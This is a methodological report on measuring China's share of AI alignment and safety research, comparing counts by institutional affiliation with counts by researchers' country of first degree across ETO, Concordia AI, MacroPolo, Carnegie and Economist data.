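# Counting Chinese contributions to AI alignment research: by institution or by researcher's origin

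## What makes an alignment paper Chinese?

Alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Universities and companies in both the United States and China publish it, and some of the people who write the American papers earned their first degrees in China. China's share of the field therefore depends on whether papers are classified by the authors' employers or by where the authors first went to university. A paper from a US university whose first author has a bachelor's degree from Beijing can correctly be classified as American by employer and as partly Chinese by first degree.

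An *affiliation count* classifies a paper or an author by the country of the institution listed on the paper. An *origin count* classifies an author by the country they come from, usually taken to be the country of their first degree. Several organisations publish affiliation counts for AI safety, but nobody appears to have published an origin count for alignment authors. The talent studies that record origin sample machine learning as a whole, mainly through authors at NeurIPS, a leading annual conference, so any figure for the origins of alignment researchers is inferred from data on the larger field.

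### Seven meanings of "Chinese"

A paper can be classed as Chinese by at least seven facts about a researcher: the location of the workplace, the headquarters of the employer, the country of the first degree, the country of the doctorate, birthplace, citizenship and ethnicity. A professor who grew up, studied and now teaches in Wuhan counts as Chinese by any of these criteria. The choice of criterion matters for researchers who have moved between countries and for companies that have opened laboratories abroad.

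Workplace is the easiest criterion to observe, because authors print it under their names. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses it to assign papers to countries. The documentation for ETO's *Research Almanac* gives the example of an imaginary Jane Smith, who publishes from the University of Texas and then moves to the University of Tokyo. Her Texas papers still count as American after the move, while her later papers count as Japanese, even if she grew up in Chicago.

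Counting researchers by their employer's headquarters gives a different result from counting them by where they work whenever a company employs people outside its home country. The think tank MacroPolo, which ran the best-known study of where AI researchers come from and work, has used both methods. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) went by headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. MacroPolo (2020) went by the researcher's location. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* records both. For example, someone who works for the Chinese company Tencent in the United States has "USA" as current country and "China" as headquarters country. A count that uses the headquarters country is a *headquarters count*.

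Some lists mix location and headquarters without a stated rule. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) identified eleven key Chinese research groups. One is Microsoft Research Asia, which is in China but belongs to an American company, so a count by headquarters alone would exclude it. Another is the Responsible AI team of ByteDance, a Chinese company. The researchers who did that team's relevant safety work were in the United States, so a count by location alone would exclude it.

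A researcher's first and graduate degrees can also come from different countries. MacroPolo uses the first degree to determine a researcher's country of origin and codes graduate school separately, by the highest degree earned or in progress. It would therefore classify a Stanford doctoral student with a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing as Chinese by origin but American by graduate school. In this report, a *Chinese-origin researcher* is someone with an undergraduate degree from a university in China, unless a source uses another definition.

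Many readers take "Chinese researcher" to refer to birthplace, citizenship or ethnicity, but papers almost never state these. Analysts therefore use substitutes, each with its own errors. The 2019 MacroPolo study used the term "Chinese-born" for authors but identified them by the location of their undergraduate institution, or of their high school where that was available. Citizenship can change, and it has no fixed relation to where a person trained. Ethnicity is an even looser guide, since a researcher with a Chinese surname may come from Singapore or California rather than Shanghai.

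Labels on published tables do not always make clear what is being counted. ETO's *AI safety* page counts articles by the location of the authors' organisations, but its column notes describe some articles as lacking information about "author nationality". Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, is more careful with a similar chart, stating in the caption that the shares do not measure author nationality. The term "China" also needs a definition. MacroPolo's tracker, for example, includes Hong Kong but lists Taiwan separately.

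### Alignment research and AI safety research

"Alignment" is no easier to define than "Chinese". Most databases count *AI safety research*, a wider category that includes alignment, robustness (whether a system holds up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), evaluation, fairness and explainability. ETO defines it as research on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. Its list of topics includes alignment with human values and intentions, as well as bias, monitoring, testing and user training. ETO says the definition is deliberately broad and warns that readers with a narrower idea of safety may have a different body of research in mind.

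*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines the field even more broadly, with alignment methods as only one part. The report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides safety research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and society's resilience to failures and misuse.

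The definition of alignment also varies. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) identify at least three meanings in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Under "task reliability", an aligned system does what people ask of it. Under "social judiciousness", it does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" concerns advanced future systems that might pursue their own aims and escape human control. These priorities can conflict. For example, stopping a language model from inventing facts improves task reliability, but someone worried about takeover may object because it makes the system more competent without making its aims safer.

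The definition at the head of this section refers to what developers and users intend, so it fits work on task reliability most closely. It also covers much of the work on takeover avoidance, since developers do not intend their systems to seize control. It excludes much of the work on social effects.

The definition of alignment affects a national count when researchers in different countries favour different topics. Concordia AI classes "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, as alignment. The Singapore report discusses it mainly as a safeguard for models that anyone can download. If Chinese groups wrote an unusually large number of unlearning papers, counting those papers as alignment would raise China's share. Concordia AI also points out that the Chinese term for AI safety (人工智能安全) includes AI security, which means protecting systems against attack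 and theft. A search for the Chinese term will therefore return papers that an English-speaking analyst would put in another field.

### Rules for dividing the credit

After deciding which papers to include and which fact makes an author Chinese, an analyst must decide how to count papers with several authors. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018*, found 32 distinct counting methods in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, and noted that many studies never justify the one they use. In her framework, a counting method consists of a basic unit (say, the author), an object of study (say, the country) and a rule for turning units into scores. An affiliation count and an origin count can share all three but link authors to countries differently.

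Four scoring rules matter here. Suppose a paper has *n* authors and the chosen attribute assigns *m* of them to China.

- *Whole counting*, also called full counting, gives China 1 if *m* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Every other country with an author on the paper also gets 1.
- *Fractional counting* splits one unit of credit equally among the authors, so China gets *m*/*n*.
- *First-author counting* gives the whole unit to the country of the first person listed.
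- *Anchor-author counting* looks only at the last two or three names, on the view that these people probably guided the work.

ETO uses whole counting for countries, so a paper with two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. The national totals then add up to more than the number of papers, and shares can add up to more than 100%. Bibliometricians often criticise whole counting for this, though *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) also reports the defence that the two main rules may measure different things, with whole counting showing how often a country takes part and fractional counting estimating how much it contributes. When researchers in the United States and China write more papers together, both countries' whole counts can rise while the number of papers stays the same.

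Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, describe variants of fractional counting that divide a paper's credit equally among its authors, addresses, organisations or countries. They argue for dividing by author or by address, using the example of a paper with nine authors at one organisation and one at another. Dividing by organisation gives each organisation half the credit, whereas dividing by author gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The second split probably better reflects who did the work, but it is still a guess, since nine junior authors may have done less than the tenth.

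First-author counting assumes that the first person listed is the main contributor. *Our Recommendations*, a guide from Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science database, notes that economists and mathematicians conventionally list authors alphabetically, so the first name doesn't show who contributed most. The anchor rule assumes that the last author is the most senior. Concordia AI used it to find research groups rather than to divide credit, and listed a group if one of its researchers had been an anchor author on at least three papers about frontier AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly credits each paper to the organisation that presumably led it, so a paper by university researchers with one Google DeepMind co-author does not count as DeepMind's.

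### One paper, counted every way

The following paper is hypothetical. It has four authors, in this order:

- **A** has a first degree from Tsinghua and is a doctoral student at Princeton.
- **B** has a first degree from the University of Michigan and is a professor at Princeton.
- **C** has a first degree from Fudan University in Shanghai and works in Beijing for a US company.
- **D** has a first degree from Peking University and is a professor there.

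A and B count as American by workplace, while C and D count as Chinese. Only D counts as Chinese by the employer's headquarters, because C's employer is based in the United States. A, C and D all count as Chinese by where they earned their first degree. The table shows China's credit under each combination. In the anchor-author rows, the anchor authors share one unit of credit equally.

| Scoring rule | By workplace | By headquarters | By first degree |
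|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| First author (A) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anchor, last two (C, D) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Anchor, last three (B, C, D) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Under fractional counting, China's share of the same paper is three times as large in the first-degree column as in the headquarters column. The first author is American by affiliation but Chinese by origin. Whole counting doesn't show this disagreement, because both countries have at least one author under every attribute and therefore always get full credit.

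Whole counting can also exaggerate the disagreement between affiliation and origin counts. Without C and D, the paper would come from Princeton alone, and China would get no credit by workplace under either rule. By first degree, China would get 0.5 under fractional counting and 1 under whole counting, because of A. Affiliation and origin counts differ most for papers like this, where every author is at a US institution and at least one studied in China.

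Smaller decisions also change the numbers. If the analyst divides credit for the original four-author paper equally among the three organisations, Princeton, the company's Beijing laboratory and Peking University each get a third, and China's credit by workplace rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If B went to high school in Chengdu before leaving for Michigan, B still counts as American by first degree. But MacroPolo's 2019 rule, which used the high school's location instead when it was known, would count B as Chinese and raise China's fractional credit by origin to 1.

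### What each count can answer

Fractional counting by workplace is the natural way to measure a country's research capacity, meaning how much alignment work its laboratories can carry out. C counts toward China under this method because the work happens in Beijing. A headquarters count suits the narrower question of which country's companies and universities employ the researchers and presumably set their priorities.

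An origin count measures the output of an education system. The 0.75 in the table means that three of the four authors were undergraduates at Chinese universities. They did not necessarily train as researchers in China. A, for example, is learning to do research at Princeton. The country of the doctorate may therefore be a better guide to which country produces alignment researchers, as opposed to able graduates.

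None of these counts shows where an idea came from. Every number in the table would be the same whether the paper's method extended one that D published in Beijing two years earlier or B's group invented it at Princeton.

This is why it helps to distinguish *talent flow*, the movement of researchers between countries for study or work, from *idea flow*, the use in one country of a method, result or dataset first developed in another. A's move from Beijing to Princeton is talent flow from China to the United States. It becomes idea flow as well only if A brings a technique from Tsinghua and colleagues at Princeton adopt it. If A learns the whole subject after arriving, there is talent flow but no idea flow. There can also be idea flow without talent flow, as when a group in California downloads a dataset from Peking University and builds on it.

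Analysts usually trace the flow of ideas through citations. NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering, treats citations as an indication of how knowledge moves between places. But analysts normally assign each cited paper to a place by institutional affiliation. If a researcher worked out an idea as an undergraduate at Tsinghua and first published it from Princeton, a Beijing laboratory that cites the paper will appear to be importing an American idea.

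## How much alignment research comes from Chinese institutions?

Between 2019 and 2024, about 12% of English-language AI safety articles had an author at an institution in China, and about 21% had one at an institution in the United States. ETO, a Georgetown data project, publishes these figures in its online *Research Almanac*, probably the most systematic count of the field by affiliation. The figures cover AI safety broadly and do not separate out alignment, so China's share of alignment papers could be higher or lower than 12%.

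### How ETO arrives at 12%

ETO begins with the Merged Academic Corpus, its database of more than 280 million scholarly articles from journals, conferences and preprint servers. A set of classifiers picks out the articles about AI, and a further classifier picks out the safety articles among them. ETO then identifies the organisations listed for each author and the country of each, and credits the countries by whole counting.

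The table shows the five countries with the most articles. "Top-cited" articles are the most-cited 10% from each year.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Top-cited articles | Share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
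| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 2% |

China had 57 articles for every 100 American ones over the whole period, but the gap narrowed quickly. From 2019 to 2024, Chinese output grew by a factor of 4.65 and American output by a factor of 1.66, so the ratio of Chinese to American articles rose by a factor of about 2.8. ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, which makes these growth rates less certain.

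American articles average 48.1 citations and Chinese articles 35.5. China's fast growth may explain part of the gap, since its articles are newer and have had less time to collect citations. The top-cited list avoids this problem because it compares articles only with others from the same year. About 13.9% of American articles and 13.5% of Chinese articles are on it, compared with 4.3% of Indian articles.

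Chinese output is more concentrated than American output. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles (646), but Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494) come next, ahead of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (452) and Stanford (445). Tsinghua has the most top-cited articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Baidu (76) are among the top ten companies, though Microsoft has 326.

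China's share of safety articles is smaller than its share of some other parts of AI. In ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026), which uses the same years and rules, China has 19% of articles on autonomous systems and the United States 18%. For medical applications of AI, China has 15% and the United States 21%. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) put China's share of all AI publications at nearly 36% by 2025. That number isn't directly comparable with ETO's, because Hung used a different database, fractional counting and a later year, but it also suggests that China's share is smaller in safety than in AI overall.

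### What the classifier picks up

To build the safety classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these and agreed with the staff 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough labelling rules, most based on keywords and similar patterns, and trained the classifier on the labels that the rules produced.

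ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus reports how the model performed against human labels. The model's precision was 73.1%, meaning that about 27 of every 100 articles it flagged were not about safety. Its recall was 79.8%, meaning that it missed about 20 of every 100 safety articles. These errors largely cancel in the total, because at those rates the true number of safety articles would be about 92% of the number flagged. They would distort the comparison between countries only if the model made more mistakes on one country's articles than on another's. ETO gives error rates only for the model as a whole, so this can't be checked from the published figures.

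The breadth of ETO's definition is a bigger problem for anyone interested in alignment. The country shares in the first table imply a world total of about 56,000 articles. The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 585 safety papers for the same six years. It looked only at three leading machine-learning conferences and used a much narrower definition, with fairness, explainability and factual reliability in separate categories. Much of the difference comes from the number of venues, since ETO also covers journals and preprints, but the two projects are clearly describing different fields.

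Even under the post's narrower definition, alignment is a minority of safety research. The post lists 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 and classes 457 (20%) as alignment training and 164 (7%) as scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems whose work they can't easily check). It doesn't break these papers down by country.

Suppose that alignment makes up a tenth of ETO's safety articles and that China wrote 12% of the rest. China's share of all safety articles would then be about 11% if it wrote 5% of the alignment articles, and about 14% if it wrote 30% of them. An overall share of about 12% is therefore compatible with a wide range of shares for alignment.

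### Articles that the count misses or can't place

ETO excludes articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract. It also holds fewer Chinese publications than it once did, because ETO and many other organisations outside China have lost access to databases of China-based journals. Both gaps lower China's count, though probably less for alignment than for safety as a whole, since the Chinese groups best known for alignment publish much of their work in English and at international conferences.

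Other omissions probably lower the American count. The corpus covers journals, preprint servers and similar venues, so it misses a good deal of alignment work that appears only in blog posts and company reports. It also misses research that companies never publish. Many of the companies and non-profits behind this missing work are in the United States.

The corpus also includes articles with no country attached. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac, these stay in the world total but may not count for any country. The page doesn't show how many there are, but the number is probably large, because the shares of the ten leading countries add up to only 57%, even though whole counting includes international papers more than once. At least 43% of the articles, or roughly 24,000, therefore have no recorded author in any of those ten countries.

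Countries outside the top ten probably don't account for all of the 24,000 articles. Japan, in tenth place, has 931, so it would take about 25 more countries with as many articles as Japan to fill the gap. Many of the 24,000 presumably have no country data.

If all those articles lacked country data, China's share of the articles that ETO can assign to a country would be at least 21% instead of the headline 12%, and the American share would be at least 37% instead of 21%. The true shares must be somewhere in between, because countries outside the top ten also publish safety research. The ratio between China and the United States is more reliable than either share, provided that data are missing about equally often for both.

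Preprints are one likely source of the gap. Servers such as arXiv often list a preprint's authors but not their institutions, which appear in the paper itself. ETO combines several databases and uses its own software to fill in missing organisations, but acknowledges that the software misses some. Alignment researchers rely heavily on preprints, so missing institutions may affect counts of alignment research more than counts of safety research as a whole.

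### Authors with two employers, and companies with two countries

Some authors list more than one institution. If a professor with a full-time post at Tsinghua and a visiting post at Stanford lists both on a solo paper, ETO's rule counts the paper once for China and once for the United States. The visiting post adds as much to the national totals as the full-time one. ETO's figures therefore don't distinguish papers by one researcher with posts in both countries from collaborations between researchers in China and the United States.

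Changing jobs may have a similar effect. ETO merges the versions of a paper into one record that includes the authors and institutions from every version. If someone posts a preprint while at Princeton and then lists a Beijing employer on the published version, the merged record could contain both institutions. The article would count for both countries, even though its author never worked in both at once.

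Companies with laboratories abroad are hard to count for a different reason. ETO counts by workplace in principle, but in practice it takes the country from a record of the organisation. Its software converts the text under an author's name into a standard organisation name and looks for that organisation in ROR, a public registry of research organisations. If it finds a match, the article gets the country listed there. If not, ETO uses a model to try to infer the country. ETO has no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in the corpus, though most of these are probably small or obscure and have few articles.

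For multinational companies, a count by workplace can become a count by headquarters. ETO's documentation gives "Google UK" as an example of the many names that authors use for Google. If the software treats "Google UK" as another name for Google, an article written in London will probably count as American. Similarly, an article from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counts for China if the software recognises the laboratory as a separate organisation there, but for the United States if it matches the author to Microsoft as a whole.

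Researchers can test such cases only in part, because licences keep the full corpus closed. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a dataset built by applying the same safety classifier to OpenAlex, the open database that Hung used. An analyst could select the safety articles from that dataset and apply a different counting rule.

### Why the American share fell from 40% to 21%

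ETO has released its safety figures three times, each time for a later period. China's share stayed at 12% while the American share fell by almost half.

| Years covered | All articles | US share | China share | US share of top-cited | China share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

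The earliest figures are from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, and those for 2018–2023 are from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. At least part of the apparent steep decline in the American column must come from changes in the data. The 2018–2023 release has about 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000), and the next release has 11,829. The total should have gone up, because the later release dropped 2018 and added 2024, a much bigger year for safety research, and American output was growing.

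ETO changed its data before the latest release. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* (2025) describes new software for identifying authors' institutions, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected errors in the old ones. ETO warned that some publication counts had fallen as a result. It also dropped the Web of Science database, and with it about 7% of its publications, but found that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields. A 7% loss would cut 13,500 American articles to about 12,600, which is still more than the 11,829 in the latest release.

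The corrected affiliations are therefore an obvious possible explanation for some of the fall in the American safety share from 30% to 21%, but ETO doesn't make this connection, and it gives no reason for the earlier fall from 40% to 30%. *Still a drop in the bucket* comments only on the top-cited articles, describing American authors as down "a couple percentage points relative to European authors". The published figures show a larger change, with the American share falling from 58% to 44% and the European share rising from 15% to 17%.

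Figures from the three releases therefore can't be reliably compared. The growth rates of 66% and 365% are better evidence that China is catching up, because ETO calculated both from the same version of the data.

ETO's wording has also changed between releases, which affects how people read the numbers. In the first release, ETO wrote that 40% of the articles had "American authors" and 12% had "Chinese authors". In the next, it described the data correctly, referring to authors from American organisations and "Chinese-affiliated" authors. But the notes on the current tables still refer to "author nationality".

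The news site Semafor used the looser wording when it reported on the first release. It wrote that 5% of the AI papers "published by American authors" between 2017 and 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% for China. Many readers would take this as a comparison of American and Chinese people, although ETO compared institutions.

### Concordia AI's list of frontier safety papers

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, has made a much smaller count that comes closer to measuring alignment research. For *The State of AI Safety in China*, it collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 that concerned the safety of frontier AI, mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research, and had a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". It left out safety papers on smaller models, which ETO would include.

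Concordia AI's list averaged 6 papers a month in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the next six, or roughly 130 papers in total. ETO counted 6,772 Chinese articles over six years, or about 94 a month. Alignment was the most common topic on Concordia AI's list, which makes the list better evidence about Chinese alignment research than ETO's total. But Concordia AI didn't compile a matching list for other countries, so its list can't be used to calculate China's share of world output.

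The condition about Chinese authors is also vaguer than ETO's rule. The report's description of its method sets no threshold for "substantial" and doesn't specify whether "Chinese" refers to a person or an institution. A paper from Beijing with one American co-author presumably qualifies, but it is unclear whether a paper from Princeton with three authors who grew up in China would.

An advantage of such a condition over whole counting is that it can exclude papers on which a Chinese institution played only a minor part. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of the safety papers in the LessWrong post's sample but, by the post's assessment, led only 42 of them. Chinese institutions might have a similar gap between the papers they appear on and the papers they lead, which can't be seen from ETO's count.

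Concordia AI used the anchor authors on these papers to identify 11 key research groups, most of them at universities. Its previous report, from October 2023, had listed 13. The number fell because Concordia AI applied a stricter rule, and it believed that more Chinese groups were becoming interested in safety. It dropped five groups that had too few recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua because Professor Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both, and added four others.

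Two of the 11 groups, Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance's Responsible AI team, did their safety work outside the country where their company is based. Microsoft Research Asia's Societal AI team and the University of Science and Technology of China wrote a preprint on preventing the misuse of AI in chemistry. Counting by company headquarters would make the preprint a US–China collaboration even if every author worked in China.

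The ByteDance team's papers covered unlearning and watermarks for model-generated text. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, put one of the unlearning papers on its list of the best safety papers of 2023. Concordia AI included the team in its list of key Chinese groups but left it off its chart of the groups' locations in China because the researchers were in the United States.

A strict workplace rule would remove one of these two groups and a strict headquarters rule would remove the other, leaving ten either way. Neither rule depends on where the researchers studied.

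The monthly figures are now more than two years old. Concordia AI released a new edition of the report, with a companion website, on July 14, 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026) reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly one in ten of the Chinese frontier safety papers in Concordia's database. The lab has a dedicated safety programme but also develops its own large models.

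The ChinaTalk article also suggests why Chinese institutions might produce less safety research than the number of interested researchers would imply. Its author met many people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but found few jobs outside poorly funded doctoral programmes. Chinese law makes it hard for private or foreign donors to fund independent organisations, while the author estimates that Western philanthropists give $250–600 million a year to AI safety. This is one writer's account, and the spending figure is rough. If the account is right, an affiliation count partly measures where the jobs are, because when a graduate leaves Beijing for an alignment job in California, their later papers count for the United States.

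## How many leading AI researchers come from China, and where do they work?

At NeurIPS 2022, about 47% of authors had a first degree from a university in China, but 28% worked or studied at a Chinese institution. Both figures come from MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, the template for later counts of AI researchers by origin. The tracker covers machine learning as a whole, so it doesn't measure how far the two counts differ in alignment research.

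### How MacroPolo built the tracker

Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee produced the first edition, which MacroPolo's parent organisation, the Paulson Institute, announced in 2020. They started from the 1,428 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019 and drew 175 at random. They then took every author of those papers, 675 people in all, and looked each one up on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. For the second edition, MacroPolo did the same with 186 papers from NeurIPS 2022, which had 867 authors. (Its method note gives the number of papers accepted that year as both 2,671 and 2,761. The lower number fits the stated acceptance rate of 25.7%.)

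For each author, MacroPolo recorded the first degree, graduate school, workplace and employer's headquarters. It also noted whether the author was still a graduate student and whether they worked in academia or the private sector.

The career of the computer scientist Kaiming He shows why the tracker needs so many fields. According to *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, He studied at Tsinghua, took his doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. There he and his colleagues wrote the paper on "residual" neural networks that *Nature* ranks as the most cited of this century. At that point, the tracker would have recorded his first degree, graduate school and workplace as Chinese (it treats Hong Kong as part of China), and his employer's headquarters as American. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,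 so his workplace would be recorded as American too.

When an author lists several institutions on a paper, MacroPolo uses the one in the author's email address, so each author counts toward only one country, whereas ETO credits every country listed. MacroPolo's national shares are shares of people rather than papers, so a paper with nine authors has nine times the weight of a paper with one. MacroPolo uses fractional counting only to rank institutions.

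### The two counts in 2019 and 2022

Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) gives the shares by institution for both years. The origin shares come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The table takes the share of researchers at US organisations in 2022 who had graduated from Chinese universities from Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That figure also originated with the Paulson Institute.

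| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Authors at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Ratio of the two | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Gap between the two | 18 points | 19 points |
| Authors at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Share of authors at US institutions with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% |

In 2019, China's share of authors was more than two and a half times as large when counted by origin as when counted by affiliation. Most of the difference came from authors working in the United States. Among authors with a first degree from China, 56% were at US institutions, 37% at Chinese ones, and about 7% in other countries.

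MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) describes a thought experiment in which every researcher from China who was studying or working in the United States goes home. The US would lose 29% of its top researchers, China would more than double its own number, and the American lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. MacroPolo meant this as a warning about visa policy. An analyst can produce much the same change by counting these researchers by origin instead of institution, which credits them to China.

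In the last row of the table, the Chinese-origin share of researchers at US institutions rises from 27% to 38%. It rose because everyone else at US institutions fell from 43% of all NeurIPS authors to 26%, while Chinese-origin researchers there stayed at 16%. US institutions had 59% of all authors in the first year and 42% in the second, and 27% of 59% and 38% of 42% are both 16%. The rise therefore doesn't show that Chinese-origin researchers were moving to the United States in greater proportion than before.

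By 2022, researchers with first degrees from China (38%) and the United States (about 37%) were the two largest groups of leading AI researchers at US institutions. MacroPolo reports that the two groups together made up 75% of the total, up from 58% in 2019. The US share given here is 75% minus the Chinese share.

### How precise are these shares?

MacroPolo states a 7% margin of error at 95% confidence for both years. That margin fits the number of papers sampled, not the number of authors. For a random sample of *n* independent items, the 95% margin for a percentage is at most 98/√*n* points. That is 7.2 points for 186 papers, or 6.9 after a small correction because the sample was a sizable share of the conference's papers. For 867 authors it would be 3.3 points.

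Neither margin is quite right for a share of authors, because MacroPolo picked papers and took all 867 people on them rather than picking people independently. Statisticians call this cluster sampling. Co-authors often come from the same laboratory, and many probably studied in the same country. If the first author of a paper has a degree from Wuhan, the second is more likely than a random NeurIPS author to have a Chinese degree too, so looking up the second author adds less information than looking up a random one.

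The usual correction is the *design effect*, which shows how many times larger the variance is than it would be if the authors were independent. For papers with about the same number of authors, it is

design effect = 1 + (*b* − 1) × *r*

where *b* is the average number of authors per paper and *r* measures how alike co-authors are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (always from the same country). In the 2022 sample *b* is 867/186, or about 4.7. MacroPolo's method note gives no value for *r*. If *r* were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 3.7 × 0.3, or about 2.1. The 867 authors would then be worth about 413 independent ones, and the margin on the 47% figure would be 4.8 points.

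If *r* were 1, the margin would be 7.2 points, the same as for 186 papers. MacroPolo's stated 7% is therefore close to a worst case for author shares, though unusually long author lists could make the true margin slightly larger.

The growth between 2019 and 2022 remains clear after this correction. China's origin share rose by 18 points, with a margin of about 7 points if *r* is 0.3 and 10 points if it is 1. Its affiliation share rose by 17 points, with a margin of at most 8. The change from 27% to 38% among researchers at US institutions is less certain, with a margin of about 9 points if *r* is 0.3, because it is based on only about 400 authors in 2019 and 360 in 2022. It is even less certain that the gap held steady at 18 to 19 points. If *r* is 0.3, the true gap could have grown or shrunk by about 5 points without the change appearing in the samples.

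Missing data may also skew the percentages. Sheehan and Zhuang found that exactly 100 of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample were Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions. That is 15% of the sample, but the published percentages imply 16%. MacroPolo likely left authors out of the percentages when it couldn't find their first degree, which would mean it left out about 60. If those authors were more or less likely than the rest to come from China, the origin shares could be off, and a larger sample would not reduce this error.

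Counting researchers by where they worked or by where their institution was headquartered made little difference in 2019. In its 2020 analysis, MacroPolo found that 34% of the Chinese-origin authors worked in China and 37% worked for Chinese institutions. The group had fewer than 200 people, so the gap is about six researchers.

### Newer counts from NeurIPS 2025

The Carnegie Endowment and The Economist have both extended the series to NeurIPS 2025. Carnegie's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, is the larger study. Ma and Yang present it as the successor to MacroPolo's tracker, and they also remeasured NeurIPS 2022. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors.

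| China's share of authors | By first degree | By workplace | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 46% | 27% | 1.7 | 19 points |
| NeurIPS 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 41% | 1.4 | 17 points |
| NeurIPS 2025, The Economist | 51% | 37% | 1.4 | 14 points |

Both studies show more leading machine-learning researchers working in China than in the United States in 2025. Carnegie found 34% of the authors working in the United States, while La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a Spanish version of The Economist's article, gives 32% for American organisations. China therefore overtook the United States by workplace between 2022 and 2025. By origin, it was already well ahead in 2019, when the American share was 20%.

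Carnegie's sample is much larger than MacroPolo's but isn't random. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data came from OpenReview, the website where authors submit NeurIPS papers and enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang processed the entries with AI coding tools and had people check the results. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives the sample sizes: 3,153 of 9,617 authors for 2022 and 10,280 of 25,677 for 2025.

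The 10,280 authors are in the sample because they had filled in a full profile, and people who do so may differ from those who don't. A random sample of that many independent authors would have a margin of error of about one point, but that figure doesn't account for this possible bias. According to Hindustan Times, the sample has too many academics and too few people from industry. Ma and Yang say this affects the trend for Europe but not for the United States or China.

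Carnegie's and MacroPolo's figures for China in 2022, the earlier year, are nearly the same, which is somewhat reassuring because the two teams collected their data differently. Carnegie found that 46% of the researchers came from China and 27% worked there, compared with MacroPolo's 47% and 28%. Their figures for the share working in the United States differ more, at 46% for Carnegie and 42% for MacroPolo, but sampling error in MacroPolo's smaller sample could explain the gap.

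The two origin counts for 2025 differ by more than chance would easily explain. The Economist's share is 51%, 6 points below Carnegie's, and with 600 papers its margin of error is about 4 points even if co-authors always come from the same country. Carnegie has no career histories for 60% of the authors. If about 47% of those had first degrees from China, the share for the whole conference would also be 51%. The gap could arise because researchers trained in China are more likely to keep full OpenReview profiles, or because the two counts treat authors with unknown degrees differently.

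Mixing the series can therefore create false trends. Carnegie compared 2022 and 2025 with the same method and found that the Chinese share of researchers working in the United States rose by 4 points. The Economist found that about 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree in 2025, which looks like a small fall when compared with MacroPolo's 38% for 2022.

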